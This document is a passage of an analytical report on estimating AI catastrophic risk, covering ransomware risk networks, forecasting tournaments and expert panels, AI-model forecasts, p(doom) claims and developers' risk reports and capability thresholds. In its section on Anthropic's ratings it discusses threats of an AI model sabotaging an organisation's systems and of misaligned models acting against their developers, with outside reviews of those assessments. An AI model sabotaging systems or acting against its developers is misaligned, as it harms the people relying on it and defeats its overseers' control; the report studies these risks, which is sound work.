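Damage is probably fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous incidents account for much of the total. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but someone picturing a typical attack would estimate $1 million. The experts had to account for such disasters in their heads when estimating the average. Murray and colleagues think this approach probably understates the risk and advise modelling the extreme cases separately.

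The networks also assume that attackers can use the AI model unrestricted by safeguards and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimate, while leaving out attack methods that nobody has thought of lowers it. These errors may partly offset one another, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel completely.

### One question or fifty?

A simpler method would be to describe an AI model to the experts and ask them how much extra damage it will cause in a year, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the risk of an epidemic directly. SaferAI's method is not obviously better than this.

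The main argument for asking experts directly for the total is that they can allow for things the network leaves out. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it. As losses mount, companies will spend more on security, and the easiest victims will already have been robbed. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, though many will be slow to install the repairs. Governments might intervene if the damage became severe. Any of these could change the total more than an error at one stage of the network would. Murray and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their networks do not connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that usually works.

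Critics of decomposition can also argue that agreement on narrow questions is misleading. If experts agree about every stage but would disagree about the total, some of them must think the network is wrong. The organisers, who chose the network, won't see this disagreement if they ask only about the stages.

Experts who disagree about an overall estimate may be imagining different attacks. A narrow question specifies the attacker, the victim and the stage, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to concern the facts. But Murray and colleagues observe that experts can also picture different methods for the same narrow stage, and that their combined answers may then not describe any coherent attack. For example, someone asked whether a state's hackers would break in can answer without listing all the ways they might do it.

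A decomposed model also shows which stages stop attackers, which is useful whether or not its total is more accurate. A company deciding between better backups and stricter control of administrator accounts needs this information and can't get it from a single figure for yearly damage. A regulator who wants only the total has less reason to prefer fifty questions to one. It would be sensible to ask the same experts both the detailed questions and the single question about the total. A large gap between the network's total and their direct estimate would show that the network omits something they consider important, and asking them to explain the gap might reveal what it is.

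Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment falls between the two. Assessors list an AI model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it has access to, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

They place the result in a ten-level matrix that combines the harm's likelihood with its severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Three terms leave fewer places for errors to accumulate than nine stages do. But suppose assessors can only place the three terms in the bands 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%, respectively. The product could then be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Broad bands reflect the assessors' uncertainty about each term, but the resulting range may be too wide to compare with a limit. Murray and colleagues also find that the number of scenarios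 this framework generates could be overwhelming.

A third approach, by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures an attack's cost to the attacker in time, money and knowledge, instead of its probability. They drew on more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, chose representative attacks, and asked experts which steps took up at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because time, money and knowledge are hard to put on one scale. However, researchers can time a step with and without AI, while nobody can ethically run a trial of attacks on real companies. A cost estimate can't be turned into a yearly loss unless somebody also estimates how criminals will respond to lower costs.

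### Checking the estimates against real attacks

Unlike a reactor meltdown or an engineered epidemic, the event in the ransomware model is common. The baseline implies

10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128

successful attacks a year. Two years would therefore supply more than the 200 events suggested for a precise calibration curve. If investigators could count every attack of this kind, a true rate of 128 would produce between about 106 and 150 in most years, so a doubling would be obvious within twelve months.

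The team made one rough comparison between its baseline and recorded ransoms. The baseline implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this part of the criminal economy earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis recorded $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss. The total could also be correct even if the factors behind it were wrong, since twenty gangs making 100 attacks each would produce the same sum as ten gangs making 200.

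Murray and colleagues propose a test of the AI estimates too. If a network predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, that would be strong evidence against the network. The test is fair, but it can detect only large errors. Reported losses vary so much for reasons other than AI that a predicted increase of 50% would be indistinguishable from the usual variation. According to Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025.

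A failed prediction would also have more than one possible explanation. The estimates assume that all the attackers in a scenario have unrestricted use of an AI model of a given ability and that their victims' defences stay the same. If losses did not rise, SaferAI could reasonably reply that safeguards had worked, that gangs were slow to adopt the tools, or that companies had improved their security. If losses rose, the cause might be a new gang or a widespread software flaw. Testing the estimates without knowing which attackers used AI would be like testing a prediction about treated patients without knowing who took the drug. Investigators would need to record whether the attackers used AI, and roughly how capable it was, before they could compare the outcomes with the right estimate.

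The individual stages are easier to test than the total, as they were for reactors. Security companies that investigate break-ins can often tell how far an intruder got. If similar gangs had a 60% chance of getting in, records of 400 attempts would let these companies estimate that chance to within about five percentage points, and they could repeat the estimate each year as AI improved. They would need records of failed attempts as well as successful ones, but a company that has blocked an attack has little reason to report it.

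## Forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI

A global catastrophe caused by AI has never happened, so forecasters cannot base their estimates on past cases or check them against outcomes. Estimates of ransomware losses, by contrast, can be compared with real losses within a year or two. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people, and lately AI models, for a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the biorisk panel, has done this in three projects: a 2022 tournament, an expert panel that it surveys regularly, and a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, launched in September 2026.

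### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent June to October 2022 estimating the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and the rest were specialists. They could win money by persuading one another. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

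| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The most worried group, specialists in existential risk generally, had a median of 4.75%, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

The two medians in the table differ eightfold, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

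The format of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and specialists were probably less affected by the format because they are more used to small probabilities, but this is a guess.

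### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
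| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that result favours the experts. For the Olympiad result, the factor is 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the factors for all four results gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence considerably, because all four results depended on AI improving quickly and so were not independent.

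The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there they were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

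Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. Many of the questions were easy for these algorithms because they concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median was still no more accurate than the algorithm that assumed trends would continue.

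The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Some long-run estimates may still be better than others. Thirty-eight questions, many of them easy, may measure individual skill too crudely to reveal a link, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at predicting extinction. Whatever the reason, an official cannot use the results to choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

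### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, describes them as a source of precise, falsifiable forecasts.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause such an event in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The forecasts in the middle row, which the institute published separately, assume neither scenario.

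| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the two scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference is more than twelvefold for 2030.

The rows also give a rough idea of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the 2030 figures would imply a probability of

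(0.3 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08) ≈ 24%

and the 2050 figures would imply 25%. The experts could of course have expected something in between, and medians from a group need not fit together exactly. Still, the estimate of catastrophe clearly depends on a forecast of AI progress, and forecasters have repeatedly expected too little of it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives a recent example: in the summer of 2026, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. If the panel has made the same mistake, its own answers imply a risk closer to the bottom row than to the middle one.

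In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario.

### Forecasts by AI models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) puts similar questions to AI models every week. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO reports the unweighted median, which for four numbers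 is the average of the middle two.

On 10 September 2026, the median probability that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the human experts' forecasts, even those that assumed rapid progress.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the middle two must have added up to about 12%, and neither can have been below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5 gave a much lower figure. The mean would have been similar to the median, at 5.25%, but a reader who saw only the median would not know that one model had put the risk at a quarter of that.

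The institute's main reason for trusting these forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Models can also answer a great many questions and take account of news almost immediately. A white paper published with the dashboard adds preliminary forecasts of the risk under different policies.

ForecastBench is good evidence that AI models can predict ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict catastrophes, because those forecasters have not been shown to predict them well either. The institute says only that parity gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available.

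The conditional forecasts are more doubtful. On the condition that AI progressed unusually fast over the next six months, the models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought that AI models were still behind the best superforecasters.

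### What agreement between models is worth

Three similar answers out of four would be impressive if the models had reached them independently. However, all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they can read the same web pages, including the institute's own surveys. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

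n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, four forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 are worth only 1.25.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, without web access, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

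Kauk doubts that the models' estimates were independent. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the models were probably trained on published estimates. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models', which could be due to better analysis of the subject or to more overlap in their training text. Kauk's 10% is not comparable with AIRO's 12.3%, because Kauk's question had no deadline and included outcomes in which nobody dies.

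### Personal probabilities in the news

Figures from individual researchers and executives attract more attention than any survey. People often call these figures "p(doom)", but Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This is a forecast of extinction by about 2036, with 10% as a lower limit. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but then describes it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The Irish Times headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), also gives the earlier date. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22%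 over a decade, more than double the 10% in Hubinger's post.

Sources disagree about which event Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was estimating. The institute's launch post for AIRO, citing the news site Axios, says he estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Scribner, writing for Axios, gives his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", with no time horizon. An outcome can be catastrophic without killing everyone, or even a tenth of everyone, so the 25% is not safe to quote as a probability of extinction. The launch post contrasts the 25% with the expert panel's 0.3% and 2%, but some of that gap may come from differing definitions.

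Surveys can cause the same confusion. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The expert panel's estimate was 0.3% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophic" in the MIT study meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a million deaths is less than a hundredth of the panel's threshold. The same article reports that the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%, which was the AI experts' median, but omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

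Some people who give these numbers have little confidence in them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated the risk at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Why waiting settles little

Suppose one forecaster says that the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 0.47%, another says 5%, and nothing happens. The first gave a probability of 99.53% to what occurred and the second gave 95%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of

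0.9953 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally credible should now favour the first by 51 to 49. It would take about 64 such periods in a row, or more than 250 years, for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by a factor of 20, which would be fairly strong. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by a factor of about 11, but it would come too late to be of much use.

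A few years without a catastrophe can discredit only very high estimates that have a deadline. If somebody gave a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none happened, the evidence would favour the forecaster who gave 0.47% by a factor of about 20. Many estimates in the news have no deadline, so the absence of a catastrophe can never prove them wrong.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are much easier to test. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. The experts' answers therefore imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. If another forecaster said 40%, the event would favour that forecaster by a factor of 2.7, and its absence would favour the experts by a factor of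 1.4. A few dozen questions like this would provide a lot of evidence about who understands the harm that AI does, though not necessarily about who is right about a disaster thousands of times as large.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for effort when the outcome will not be known in time to score their forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. The tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

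The idea is that the easiest way to guess what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares a little about the truth, θ, and is paid for being close to the others' average, f̄. He or she loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

where f is the forecast, α is how much the truth matters to the forecaster and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what he or she expects the others to say. If other people's evidence is unbiased, both expectations are the same number, and the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly.

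Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. If three forecasters all say that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, all three collect the prize. The remedy is to include at least one person the others know to be conscientious, because they then have to match a serious answer to win.

To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, with answers due within a month. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second competed for prizes for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers scored the full range of each person's forecasts, the second group did slightly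 worse than the first.

The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, and that trying harder improves their forecasts on questions where evidence is plentiful. It cannot show that a group's forecast of extinction is right. The model assumes that each person's evidence is correct on average. If everyone's evidence is off by the same amount, b, they will all report something close to θ + b, agree with one another and win their prizes. Their scores will be just as good as if b were zero, so a panel that forecasts 3% will look equally successful whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%.

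A forecaster with a correct but unusual opinion may do badly at predicting others' views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk, and the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Misjudging others' opinions is only weak evidence that they were wrong about AI.

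Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians have made it easier to predict, with little effort, what superforecasters will say about extinction, because anyone can now start from 0.38% and adjust it slightly. Later panels may then agree more closely without having learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend the method but accept that its benefits may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

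### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probability estimates for human extinction caused by AI are too unreliable for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a sceptic can trust only on the basis of the forecaster's record on other subjects.

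They then argue that no track record could reveal a habit of overstating small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the forecasters answer different questions, it would take about 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

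These numbers are correct for that test, but the test is very inefficient. If both forecasters answered the same questions, they would tie on 99% of them, and the difference would show after about 100,000 questions. If all the questions had true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Enough questions about unlikely events would therefore reveal people who habitually say 1% when they should say less. The more serious difficulty is that those questions could not be about extinction, and nobody knows whether skill at answering them carries over to forecasting extinction.

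Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

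The last step is more a political principle than a point about forecasting. Asking for strong justification before a government bans something is reasonable. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast and is based on no better data. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but this avoids the problem only where such policies are sufficient.

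Hickman (2024) makes this objection in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing mainly that everyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that "negligible" is merely a vaguer one. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and had previously worked for the institute. Numbers also let people follow changes over time. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still disagreeing in words. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example fairly illustrates how numbers help, but invasion is much more familiar than extinction, and a single success cannot show that the forecasts were calibrated.

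Numbers also let people catch inconsistencies, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines somebody who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. Those estimates cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction already makes the overall risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "a bit more worrying", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

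In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) questions the purpose of these forecasts more than their accuracy. He writes that predictions often serve as small talk or a way to get attention, and that attention to AI may distract people from nuclear war or pandemics. Even an accurate forecast can address the wrong question. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether customers would still want mainframes. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk of AI catastrophe was exactly 6% would still not know what to do about it.

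This is a good argument against trading single numbers, but it applies less to some kinds of forecasting. Hickman also thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less than identifying what might come before a catastrophe. Harford himself sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI's economic and social effects.

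The expert panel already makes some forecasts of this kind. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

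## What AI developers report and what the rules require

Forecasting panels publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but the companies that build the most capable models mostly report the risk in words. Anthropic rates it with labels such as "low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report whether a model has reached a listed dangerous capability. European and US rules largely let these companies choose how to report the risk.

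### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers all the company's models, including those that only its own staff use. It rates four threats:

| Threat | What would happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
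| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm | "Very low" |
| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain one | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Better-resourced groups create something far worse than covid-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

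The evidence consists of capability tests, audits of the models' behaviour and descriptions of the company's safeguards. The report's summary gives no probability, range or time period for any rating. A reader can't tell from it whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, or whether it refers to the next six months or ten years.

The report gives only a relative figure for sabotage. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half. As with the estimates of how much AI adds to bioterrorism risk, this figure means little without a starting likelihood.

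For each risk, Anthropic assesses how much its models add to the risk from other developers' systems and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This distinction is useful because companies could each truthfully report a tiny added risk while the total was large. For example, if ten companies offered equally dangerous models, withdrawing one might change very little.

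Anthropic concludes from the four ratings that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion depends on how low the risks are, which readers cannot tell from the labels.

These ratings are also easy to confuse with forecasts about AI in general. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers the post by Evan Hubinger discussed in the last section. His estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's ratings, because he was forecasting the next decade of AI and the company was rating the models it already had.

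### A label that moved

Anthropic has several times rated the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions), beginning with a pilot report published in October 2025.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
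| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

Anthropic's April risk update records an increase too small to change the rating. Readers can't compare it with the August increase because neither increase was quantified. For the June rating, Anthropic first wrote "low" in the summary of its system card (the document that accompanies a new model) and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary on 25 June.

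Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the August change. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, the company attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents.

More uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk rating because, as in the reactor studies, it can raise the mean even when the median stays the same. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" could mean that it now thinks the most likely level of risk is higher, or only that it has become less sure of the level. A published range would let readers tell which it was.

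Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating more formally, with eight numbered claims. It divides the expected harm into parts by whether anyone has already observed the misalignment and how widely it affects a model's behaviour. Each part is in effect the likelihood of the misalignment multiplied by the harm it would do and the likelihood that the safeguards fail. A quantitative risk model has the same structure, but the report describes these factors in words rather than numbers.

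Risk estimates given in words are hard to combine. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On the US intelligence community's scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If we treat "somewhat likely" as "likely", or 55–80%, the safeguards would fail 20–45% of the time. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is then between 1% and 9%. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it is between zero and about 3%. Anthropic may mean something far lower than either range, but its wording is consistent with a chance as high as 9%.

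### Outside reviewers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but disputed parts of the reasoning. In particular, it thought Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might be less sensitive than the company assumed.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the "Very low" rating for automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. But by then it had run its own tests on the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field, so METR accepted the conclusion. The rating therefore seems to have been right, but readers in February did not have good enough reasons to believe it.

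Reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR's staff did not change their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

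Anthropic and a reviewer could agree that a risk is "very low" even if Anthropic means 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer means 1 in 100, a hundredfold difference. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewer would provide much better evidence if required to write down a probability before seeing the company's.

New facts can undermine a rating even if no catastrophe occurs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that, for eleven months, one of its safeguards against biological weapons had not covered some use of its models. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then revised its February rating for existing kinds of weapon, though to no higher than "low". The February rating had relied on a false belief about the safeguards.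 Regulators could record such corrections as they record near misses at reactors, and learn how often a company's assessments contain such errors.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) also names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside assessors who will work on the company's premises. They will work in a secure environment, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks Anthropic first overall. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Wide testing and outside assessors are good reasons to expect better assessments, but they do not show whether a company's past judgements of risk were accurate.

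### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's central safety document is the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight.

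On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition doesn't include a probability that somebody will use the model to cause serious harm. OpenAI's framework may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

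Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so the definition implies a risk calculation, but it gives no figure for probability or damage.

These are all capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns what is likely to happen, for example

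P(at least 100,000 deaths within a year) ≤ 0.5%

To set a risk threshold, somebody must choose the harm, the period and the highest acceptable probability. The same capability can carry very different risks. For example, a model that only 100 vetted researchers can use is much less dangerous than the same model on a public website, even though both would get the same score on a capability test.

Capability thresholds are far more common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in nine companies' policies in 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of California, Berkeley, found that the thresholds for cyberattacks generally lack explicit probabilities. A model either meets the threshold or doesn't, and companies rarely define the words that set it, such as "meaningful", "material"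 and "significant". Some policies also don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

Many companies compare a new model with AI already available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make a dangerous level of risk seem normal. If each model added 10% to its predecessor's risk, each increase might look acceptable, but after ten models the risk would be 2.6 times the original.

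A few companies use numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta's refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures measure ability or harm, and none is a probability. OpenAI's first framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. The company later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

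### Safety cases

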